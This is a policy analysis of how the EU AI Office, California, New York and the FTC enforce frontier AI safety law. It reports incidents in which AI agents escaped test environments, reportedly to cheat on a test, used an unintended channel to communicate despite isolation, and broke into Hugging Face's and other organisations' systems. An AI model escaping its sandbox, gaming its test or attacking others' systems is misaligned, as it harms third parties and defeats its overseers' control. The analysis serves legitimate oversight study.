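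Transformer also thought that even a total of 160 staff might be too few. The Office has since sought another 53 people. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that they are meant to help centralize enforcement of the Act and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision. These duties largely came with the Omnibus, so the hiring may add little to frontier safety.

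A unit of 40 can read a lot of documents, but evaluating a frontier model also requires computing power, secure access and specialists in subjects as different as virology and hacking. If the unit had ten frontier developers to watch, it would have four people for each, who would also have to study incident reports. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, which could help, but someone at the Office would still need to direct them and defend their results against a company's lawyers.

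### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Office faced its first hard case before it could enforce anything. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. They exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the test, and calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's working systems. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered three organizations' systems during tests.

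In an earlier incident that came to light later, OpenAI models escaped from testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the AI Act required.

The AI Act is meant to guard against losing control of AI, but it may not cover a model that breaks out and hacks a company during internal tests. The Act regulates products, and most of its duties begin when a company puts a product on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and it defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, argues that these definitions together leave a structural gap, since the dangerous behavior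 happened in internal tests. The research exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and this incident was unplanned.

The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until the company retires it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that a model may fall under the Act even if the company never releases it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the duty might not cover a future incident of the same kind.

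One of the two models was Sol, OpenAI's flagship, which OpenAI released to the public on July 9. If the break-in happened after that date, the Commission could argue that at least one of the models was already a product. OpenAI might answer that it was testing a version with weaker safeguards than the one it sells.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This route avoids the exemption more neatly because the company would be held responsible for its poor risk assessment, with the escape as evidence. Legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far.

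The OpenAI incidents are also harder to penalize because they happened before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to fine. The companies' duties already applied, but a company would surely argue that the Commission can't punish a breach from before that date. Bad practices that continued into August would be easier to penalize.

### The letters

The AI Office first used its formal powers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after receiving them. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the Office. It fits with Euractiv's interview with Virkkunen, published on August 26, in which the commissioner said the requests had gone out that week. Some reports give later dates, but these appear to be the days on which officials confirmed the news. 虎嗅网 dates the confirmation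 to August 29, and TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) dates it to a press briefing on September 1.

Euractiv reports that the Office sent two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they follow copyright rules, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. The safety questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models, although many accounts say they went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen did not name the developers who received them. She said that the Office had left out other developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

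The Office's safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen later told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Office was therefore asking about the problem behind the Hugging Face incident without first having to prove that the incident broke the law.

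In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. It isn't clear whether either company had also received requests in August.

More questions followed in November. The Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. (Bloomberg dates the questions about EU victims to October, so some of these reports may describe the same letters.)

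On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The public reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic as companies the Office has questioned about incidents. Google disclosed on September 18 that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, an incident that could also have prompted questions. The Office may have questioned Google without this being reported, or it may have started with the incidents that came to light first.

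### Two MEPs and a commissioner

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said in the autumn that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. He also thought the Commission worked too slowly for a technology that changes this fast. His criticism is harder to dismiss than an opponent's because he belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

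Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the law is strong enough but the Office lacks support. He told Soares that the Commission must give it "the political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately". Having negotiated the law, Benifei has a reason to blame any failure on its execution. Still, his distinction between political backing and resources is useful, because more hiring would not help much if commissioners were unwilling to approve a difficult case.

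Benifei also complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post", according to 高. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the incident under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the post, or if it went to the Office and nobody told Parliament.

In reply, Commissioner Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin on October 14 that the Office had "started enforcing these rules" and listed the subjects of its requests. Asked in September about calls for new safeguards, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place". AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) describes the same official position, which rests on the threat of huge fines or even bans.

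Virkkunen's defense is convincing on speed, since three weeks is quick for a new enforcer, especially in August, when much of Brussels is on holiday. The spokesperson's claim is harder to accept because lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents that prompted the question. The Commission's interpretation may be right, but the Commission has yet to defend it in a case.

In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, two other civil society groups, two MEPs and several researchers called for the Commission to go beyond letters and use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

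### Why the Office started with questions

The simplest explanation is that the Office is following ordinary procedure. Before it had any formal powers, the European Commission explained in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that informal talks would be the "first tool of choice" and that formal powers would follow where talks were not enough. The Office has done roughly this with OpenAI and Anthropic, moving from voluntary documents to formal requests, then to further questions and perhaps soon to an investigation. A regulator that skipped the questions would also risk losing in court for failing to establish the facts. The lack of an evaluation is harder to explain this way, because the Act lets the Office go straight to one when it investigates a systemic risk, and models that escape and attack companies would seem to pose such a risk.

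A lack of staff may help explain the AI Office's caution. Sending questions takes little work, while an evaluation could occupy a large part of a 40-person unit for weeks. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 20 people for its September article, found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement. A staff shortage would also explain why the Office sent similar questions to many companies at once. It doesn't explain all of the caution, since the Office could have brought in outside experts for one important evaluation.

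Legal doubt explains the order of events particularly well. A company can contest a fine by arguing that the Act exempts its tests. If it won, every other developer would know that the Office had no power over internal testing. Requests for information carry much less risk, and they may give the Commission the facts it needs to get around the exemption, such as whether the escaped model was already on sale or whether the company had noticed warning signs.

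There is some evidence of political caution, though most of it concerns new laws. The New York Times reported that von der Leyen and the other commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, because doing so alone could harm Europe's economy and its relations with other powers. It also found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. But nobody has produced an instruction to treat a company leniently, or an official who describes one. The Office's choice of targets also counts against political caution as an explanation, since a regulator that mainly wanted to avoid trouble with Washington would probably not have begun with two of America's leading AI companies.

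The timing of the possible investigations fits more than one explanation. In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement in the hope that Trump was now weaker. A month later, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases. Commissioners might have felt freer to act after the election. But the Office had sent its questions well before the election and needed time to read the answers, so the cases might have reached this stage in December anyway.

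Procedure and legal doubt seem to explain most of the Office's choices so far, and its small staff probably explains why there has been no evaluation. Political caution could become more important at the next steps, where commissioners have to formally approve a decision. If they open formal cases, the Office will need enough engineers to test what the companies have told it.

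## State enforcement in New York and California

In February 2024, while the EU was setting up its AI Office, State Senator Scott Wiener proposed a similar body for California, where most of America's frontier AI companies have their headquarters. His bill, SB 1047, would have created a Frontier Model Division. Developers would have had to certify to the division every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were following the bill's safety rules. The division would have reviewed the certificates, written guidance and charged developers fees to cover its costs, but it could have spent the fees only after the legislature appropriated them.

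### How California gave up on a new regulator

A legislative committee removed the division from the bill in August 2024. Anthropic had asked for this in a July letter, along with limits on lawsuits brought before any harm occurs. The amended bill let the attorney general seek penalties only after harm or when a threat to public safety was imminent. All that remained of the regulator was a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved the bill's thresholds and auditing rules.

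The legislature passed this weaker version. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* says the tech industry ran major lobbying campaigns against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill took no account of whether people used a model in high-risk settings. He also worried about holding back innovation in California, which by his count had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Government Technology pointed out that, with no federal law in place, the veto left frontier models unregulated everywhere in the United States.

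The first two objections look weaker in hindsight. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models above a computing threshold, regardless of how people use them, and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The two bills differ mainly in how much they require of companies.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
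| New public body | A nine-member board | None |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No such rule |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general, within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

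This suggests that Newsom's main concern in 2024 was the burden on industry. But he later received new advice as well. Wiener's follow-up bill at first covered only whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. Wiener added the reporting duties after experts appointed by Newsom recommended more transparency.

California's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. This arrangement saved the state the cost of a new agency and left no dedicated AI regulator for a hostile governor to abolish. But an emergency agency has little reason to fight for its AI work when money is short. SB 53 doesn't charge developers a fee to fund specialists, and staff who know how to organize evacuations can't easily judge whether a company has underestimated its model's risks.

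### Enforcing SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Only the attorney general can seek fines under the law, although whistleblowers can sue employers that retaliate against them. Outsiders have trouble telling how actively the state enforces the law because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and the Office of Emergency Services' first anonymized summary of them is not due until January 2027.

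In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own published framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. SB 53 requires companies to keep the promises in their frameworks, so vague promises make a company harder to sue. An attorney general who wants an easy win would look for a missing document, which is easier to prove than a broken safety commitment.

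Newsom has become stricter. In September 2026, after AI agents broke out of several companies' test environments, he ordered officials to speed up a new system of independent safety audits, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026.

### The bill New York passed and the law it got

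New York's lawmakers tried to revive the tougher approach. On June 12, 2025, they passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was inspired by SB 1047, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). Very few state senators voted against it. But IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* explains that a New York governor's ten days to sign or veto a bill begin only when the governor asks for it. Governor Kathy Hochul could therefore negotiate with the bill's sponsors for six months after it passed.

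In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with language almost identical to California's SB 53, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). On December 19 she signed the original bill, after legislative leaders had agreed to amend it in the new year. The table compares the original bill, as described by Willkie (2025), MultiState and Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, with the amended version, based on the amending bill published by the New York State Senate.

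| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing power | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Ban on releasing a model | Yes, if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Serious harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
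| Incidents to report | Critical harm, or demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of it | Four listed kinds, three of which require actual harm |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders against a company | Yes | Not mentioned |
| New office | None | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |

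Hochul's intervention removed the bill's strictest rule and cut its fines by 90%. But the deal gave New York a permanent AI office, whereas California's amendments had removed the proposed regulator. New York's lawmakers also kept the 72-hour deadline and got slightly higher fines than the flat $1 million Hochul reportedly wanted.

Hochul complained in her signing memo that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The complaint had some merit. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have had great discretion to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". A company could have followed every written rule without knowing whether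 it was allowed to release its model.

According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, a group opposed to state AI laws was also campaigning against Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's two main sponsors, who was running for Congress. Such a campaign is a warning to other legislators even if it doesn't change the sponsor's mind. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in the same week that Hochul rewrote the bill.

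Copying California made New York's law more specific, pleased the companies, and weakened Trump's complaint about a patchwork of state rules, so Hochul's choice doesn't show which of these mattered most. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states now require identical safety frameworks, so a company can write one document for both.

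### An incident the law might miss

The narrower list of reportable incidents may be the most important change. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents, mostly copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards switched off. According to Keshav Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026), the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but found an unintended way to communicate.

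The amended act clearly applies to models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may not. But it might not require a report on an incident like this one. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behavior. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply, but the company could argue that finding an unguarded channel isn't deception.

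The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have made this easier, because agents escaping and attacking another company is fairly good evidence of increased risk. California's SB 53, already in force when the break-in happened, has the same four categories as New York's amended act. California keeps its reports confidential, so the state would not tell residents whether OpenAI had filed one.

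### The office inside the Department of Financial Services

New York's AI office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services. The department supervises the state's banks and insurers, but Alston & Bird notes that its new authority also covers AI developers outside finance.

DIGIT's main power is to collect information. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. Every three months, the developer must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Developers and members of the public can report incidents to DIGIT, which can pass the reports to other government bodies. The office can also write rules to carry out the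 act, including ones that require companies to report or publish more. Such rules could fill some gaps without a new law, though a company would probably challenge one that went far beyond the act's text.

The act does not give DIGIT the power to test a model or stop its release. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, for failing to file a statement or leaving false information uncorrected. The larger fines require a lawsuit by the attorney general and apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

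Even the attorney general's fines are low. A company needs revenue of at least $500 million to count as large, so a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large company's yearly revenue. The EU's maximum for a company with $500 million in revenue is €15 million. Bad publicity may worry a developer more than New York's fine, but the office's yearly report, which begins in 2028, will present incidents only in anonymized and combined form.

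DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026, nine months after Hochul signed the law. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that the new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who previously led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), other department staff were already working on the law, and the state promised more full-time hires in the following weeks and months. Registration opened on November 10.

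A compliance lawyer is a sensible first choice for an office that mostly receives documents. But the office will also need people who have built or tested frontier models to judge whether those documents are truthful, and New York will have to compete for them with the AI companies and the testing institutes.

### What the fees can protect

The act charges large developers "pro rata shares" of what the department spends on administering it, including indirect costs. It sets no amount or cap, and it doesn't specify whether companies pay equal shares or pay according to their revenue. The total raised can't be determined from the act alone because it depends on how large the office becomes.

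Suppose, using invented numbers, that DIGIT grows to 50 people who each cost $200,000 a year, and that ten companies register. The office then costs $10 million a year, as much as Congress gives CAISI. If the companies split this equally, each pays $1 million. If two of them leave the state, the other eight pay $1.25 million each and the office still receives $10 million.

Fifty people is a plausible size for a unit in the department. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the department's digital-asset unit had close to 50 employees and would probably hire more once the department began charging crypto companies for supervision. The unit had grown even though New York City's mayor wanted the state to abandon its crypto rules. This is one case from an industry publication, but it suggests that a fee-funded unit in this department can expand despite political criticism.

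Lawmakers still decide how much of the fee money DIGIT can spend, because New York's constitution forbids spending from any state fund without an appropriation. But the fees would make it hard for a legislator to defend a cut to voters as thrift. When Congress gives CAISI less, it can spend the difference on small manufacturers or local projects, while the savings from a cut to DIGIT would go to the few large AI companies that pay the fees.

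In New York, however, the governor, not the legislature, weakened the RAISE Act. DIGIT reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints, and the governor also drafts the state budget. A future governor could appoint a superintendent who leaves posts unfilled, writes no rules and seldom passes reports to the attorney general. The companies' bills would then go down. The department also has something close to a dual mandate, because state law directs the superintendent to foster the growth of New York's financial industry and spur economic development. Although AI developers are not part of that industry, it includes banks that want the newest models.

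The fees also do not make DIGIT very dependent on the companies. DIGIT recovers its costs however strict it is, while an agency that charges for each approval loses income when it works slowly or rejects applications. Leaving New York to avoid the charge would cost a developer far more than the charge, because the act covers any model that operates even partly in the state.

The small number of payers is a bigger risk. Ten companies that each see their share of the bill will notice every new hire, and they can complain together to the governor that the office is wasteful. If the department sets the shares by revenue and one company earns 40 percent of the combined revenue, that company pays $4 million in the example above and has a strong reason to contest the budget. Banks and insurers could do the same, but there are many more of them and their interests compete.

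Even so, fees give DIGIT a better start than many state AI officials have. In a November 2026 survey of state technology officials, which StateScoop reported, 56 percent had no dedicated AI budget and 75 percent called insufficient staffing a major challenge. (Many of these officials manage their states' own use of AI, so their jobs differ from DIGIT's.)

### The attorney general's unit

On November 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to enforce the RAISE Act. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit, and hiring was under way when it was announced, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

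Separating the two bodies protects enforcement in some ways. New Yorkers elect the attorney general, so a governor who wants to avoid conflict with the AI industry can't dismiss her. The RAISE Act's fees cover the Department of Financial Services' costs, not the attorney general's, so the lawyers who would sue a company don't depend on its payments. But ASSET has no fee income to protect its budget, so it has to compete for money with the rest of the attorney general's work.

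ASSET will also handle cases on chatbots and suicide, chatbot features that harm children, intimate images, scams and privacy. These cases have victims who can testify, and an elected prosecutor will find them easier to explain to voters than a case about a misleading summary of catastrophic risk. With a small staff, the unit could neglect the RAISE Act without anyone deciding to.

The two offices depend on each other for information. DIGIT receives the confidential reports and must consider sending them to the attorney general, but it can decide not to. If a governor's appointees held them back, ASSET would need another source. James began looking for one in September, when her office asked AI workers to report dangerous or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

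### RAISE Act 2.0

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the other main sponsor of the first act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill at the end of October 2026. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, including companies that have not yet released a product, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

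These companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they have automated. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk, which would restore some of what Hochul's amendments took out. State-licensed examiners would check the companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days and limited access to company information.

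DIGIT could limit the computing power a company uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reports that fines could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A first violation lasting a month could therefore cost about $30 million, compared with $1 million now.

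The bill would make DIGIT a true safety regulator and give companies much more reason to lobby it. A company has little reason to lobby an office that files its reports, but an order limiting its computing power could delay its next model by months. DIGIT, which is only beginning to hire, would have to defend such an order against the company's engineers as well as its lawyers. Licensed examiners would help, provided companies can't choose the most lenient one.

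In early November the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee. The legislature's term ends with the year, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. They will then need Hochul's signature, as they did in 2025. She said in September that she would look for ways to build on the RAISE Act, and that the state could study safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

### Pressure from Washington

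Congress came close to blocking state AI regulation in the summer of 2025, when a large budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium until senators removed it. That autumn, as Republicans looked for another way to pass a moratorium, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to Congress in protest. James led the effort with colleagues from North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire, two of them Republicans. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted national standards instead of 50 sets of state rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

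Trump's order of December 11, 2025, called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. An executive order can't cancel a state law, though some news reports described this one as a ban on state AI laws. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The order told the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The RAISE Act's drafters seem to have considered that argument, since the act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

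The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered onerous. The federal government had allotted about $1.9 billion from its main broadband program to California and $665 million to New York. The threat covered only money that states did not need for building networks, but even a small fraction of these allotments would exceed anything the states could collect in fines. Withholding the money would also hurt rural households without fast internet, who have no connection to frontier AI, so the threat gave governors a new group of people to answer to.

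The Justice Department set up the task force. A threat to sue or withhold money, even one that officials never carry out, can influence a state deciding whether to pass a law, because its lawmakers have to weigh a possible loss against benefits they can't easily measure.

New York and California did not back down. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule. In 2026 both governors moved toward stricter rules. Hochul called the President's approach "an abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", and a White House official replied to Newsday that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Democratic governors of these two states lose few votes by fighting Trump over AI and may win some. A governor who needs the administration's goodwill might have reacted differently, so the defiance of these two doesn't show that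 the threat failed elsewhere.

The RAISE Act also lets DIGIT accept a federal reporting standard in place of New York's if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. A company that follows the federal standard must send the state copies of its reports. This addresses the complaint about duplicated paperwork while keeping the state's access to information. For now, there is little federal law for DIGIT to accept. In June 2026, a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject the Great American AI Act because of its preemption clause, and the main federal bills since then would leave stronger state laws in place.

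Keshav Narayan proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a secure platform that state financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act allows DIGIT to send its reports to other government bodies, so this would not need a new law. Other states' officials would then have copies of the reports even if a later governor of New York stopped DIGIT from acting on them.

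## The Federal Trade Commission and AI since 2025

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is already using compulsory powers to investigate AI safety incidents, while New York's AI office can't fine anyone before January 2027. The FTC, which Congress created in 1914, enforces competition law and protects consumers. It usually handles mergers, scams and misleading advertisements, and no law requires it to prevent catastrophic risk.

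The Federal Trade Commission has changed its approach to AI companies twice under President Trump. In 2025 it followed a White House instruction to look for old orders that held back AI, and canceled one. In 2026 it began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over the safety of their models.

### What consumer law can reach

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Ferguson (2024) explained the test for deception in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, before he became the agency's chairman. A company's statement, omission or conduct must be likely to mislead people who act reasonably, and it must be important to them. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company actually fooled a customer.

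Unfairness has a different test, which requires that a practice cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. Consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the injury.

A company that advertises its testing as secure could face a deception charge if one of its models escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems, provided the claim mattered to customers. A company that had promised nothing specific would be safer from this charge, and California's SB 53 has the same weakness. An unfairness charge doesn't depend on promises, and the victim could hardly have avoided the break-in. But because the victim is a business, the FTC would have to show substantial injury to that business or the people who use it, then weigh that injury against the testing's benefits.

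The word "likely" lets the FTC act before anyone is hurt, as a regulator of catastrophic risk would need to. The FTC would still have to give a court evidence of how likely the injury was, and nobody has good estimates of the chance that a given model will contribute to a disaster.

The FTC has no general power to license models or require tests before release. It also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously took away its easiest way of winning refunds for consumers in court. Most fines are for breaking an FTC rule or an earlier order, so an order matters even if the company pays nothing at first. Orders normally last 20 years, and in data security cases the FTC has often required a security program that an outside assessor checks regularly. Similar terms for a frontier developer would resemble the yearly audits in SB 1047,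 the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

### The Rytr order

The order that the FTC canceled concerned AI-generated product reviews, not catastrophic risk. It applied to Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant with more than 40 tools for writing such things as emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One tool wrote product reviews from a few keywords, and subscribers could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month.

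In September 2024, under its Democratic chair, Lina Khan, the FTC accused Rytr of breaking the law in two ways. It said Rytr had given users the means to deceive shoppers, because the tool invented specific details that users had not supplied. It also called the service unfair because large numbers of fake reviews would hurt shoppers and honest competitors. Some subscribers had allegedly produced tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and in December the FTC voted three to two to approve a final order barring the company from selling any service for generating reviews.

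Ferguson, then in the minority, objected that the complaint did not identify any published Rytr review. People who find writing hard can also use a review tool honestly, by starting from a draft and correcting it. Ferguson argued that the seller of a product with both honest and dishonest uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive. Otherwise the makers of pencils and billboards would be breaking the law too. Ferguson also cited a 1984 Supreme Court decision that Sony could sell video recorders even though some buyers would copy films illegally.

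The majority's best evidence was the number of reviews customers generated, since no one could honestly review ten thousand products. But the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew what those customers did with the text. Ferguson was willing to bring other AI cases. In the same sweep, he and the other four commissioners voted to act against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer.

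In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22 the agency set aside the Rytr order, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls the agency's first action to implement the plan. Rytr agreed to this, and the commissioners voted 2–0. Of the three commissioners who had voted for the original order, Khan had resigned and Trump had dismissed the other two.

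The Action Plan probably explains why the agency reopened a closed case, which it rarely does, but the decision to cancel the order reflects a legal view that its chairman, Ferguson, already held. He had opposed the order about six weeks before Trump won the 2024 election and ten months before the plan, so a White House effort to please the industry doesn't fully explain the cancellation.

The agency's reasoning was also narrower than the politics around it. In *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC's commissioners argued that the old order unduly burdened innovation because Rytr had not broken the law. By that reasoning, the plan gives the FTC no grounds to cancel an order that rests on a sound case. But the commissioners also wrote that the plan "requires" the review, although its recommendations do not legally bind agencies and an independent commission could have treated them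 as suggestions.

The law firm Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* took the reversal as a sign that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. This standard is demanding for catastrophic risks, because there may be no evidence of harm until a catastrophe happens. The reasoning on honest and dishonest uses would also help a frontier developer whose customer misused a model to plan an attack. The FTC would have to show that the developer knew or had reason to know about that customer, not merely that such misuse was possible.

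### The dismissals and *Trump v. Slaughter*

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. Khan's resignation left it evenly split until March, when Trump dismissed the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump accused them of none of these and wrote that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

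Slaughter and Bedoya both sued over their removal. Bedoya later dropped out of the case to look for other work, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. A federal judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case, which it decided on June 29, 2026. Removal protection was thus weak even before the Court struck it down, because an official who relied on it might have to spend more than a year out of office while paying for a lawsuit.

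In the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone. He argued that officials who use that power must therefore answer to the President, who can hold them to account only if free to dismiss them. In 1935 the Court had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal because it considered the agency's work not really executive. Roberts replied that the agency now enforces some 80 statutes, writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court.

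Roberts also doubted that protected agencies are independent in practice. In his view, freedom from the President often just makes an agency more subservient to Congress. The FTC's clash with Congress around 1980 gives that argument some support.

Justice Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that Congress had been creating agencies of this kind since 1887 and that the Constitution does not specifically address removal. The dissenters also asked why only the Federal Reserve, which the majority set apart because of its distinct history, should be exempt from the rule.

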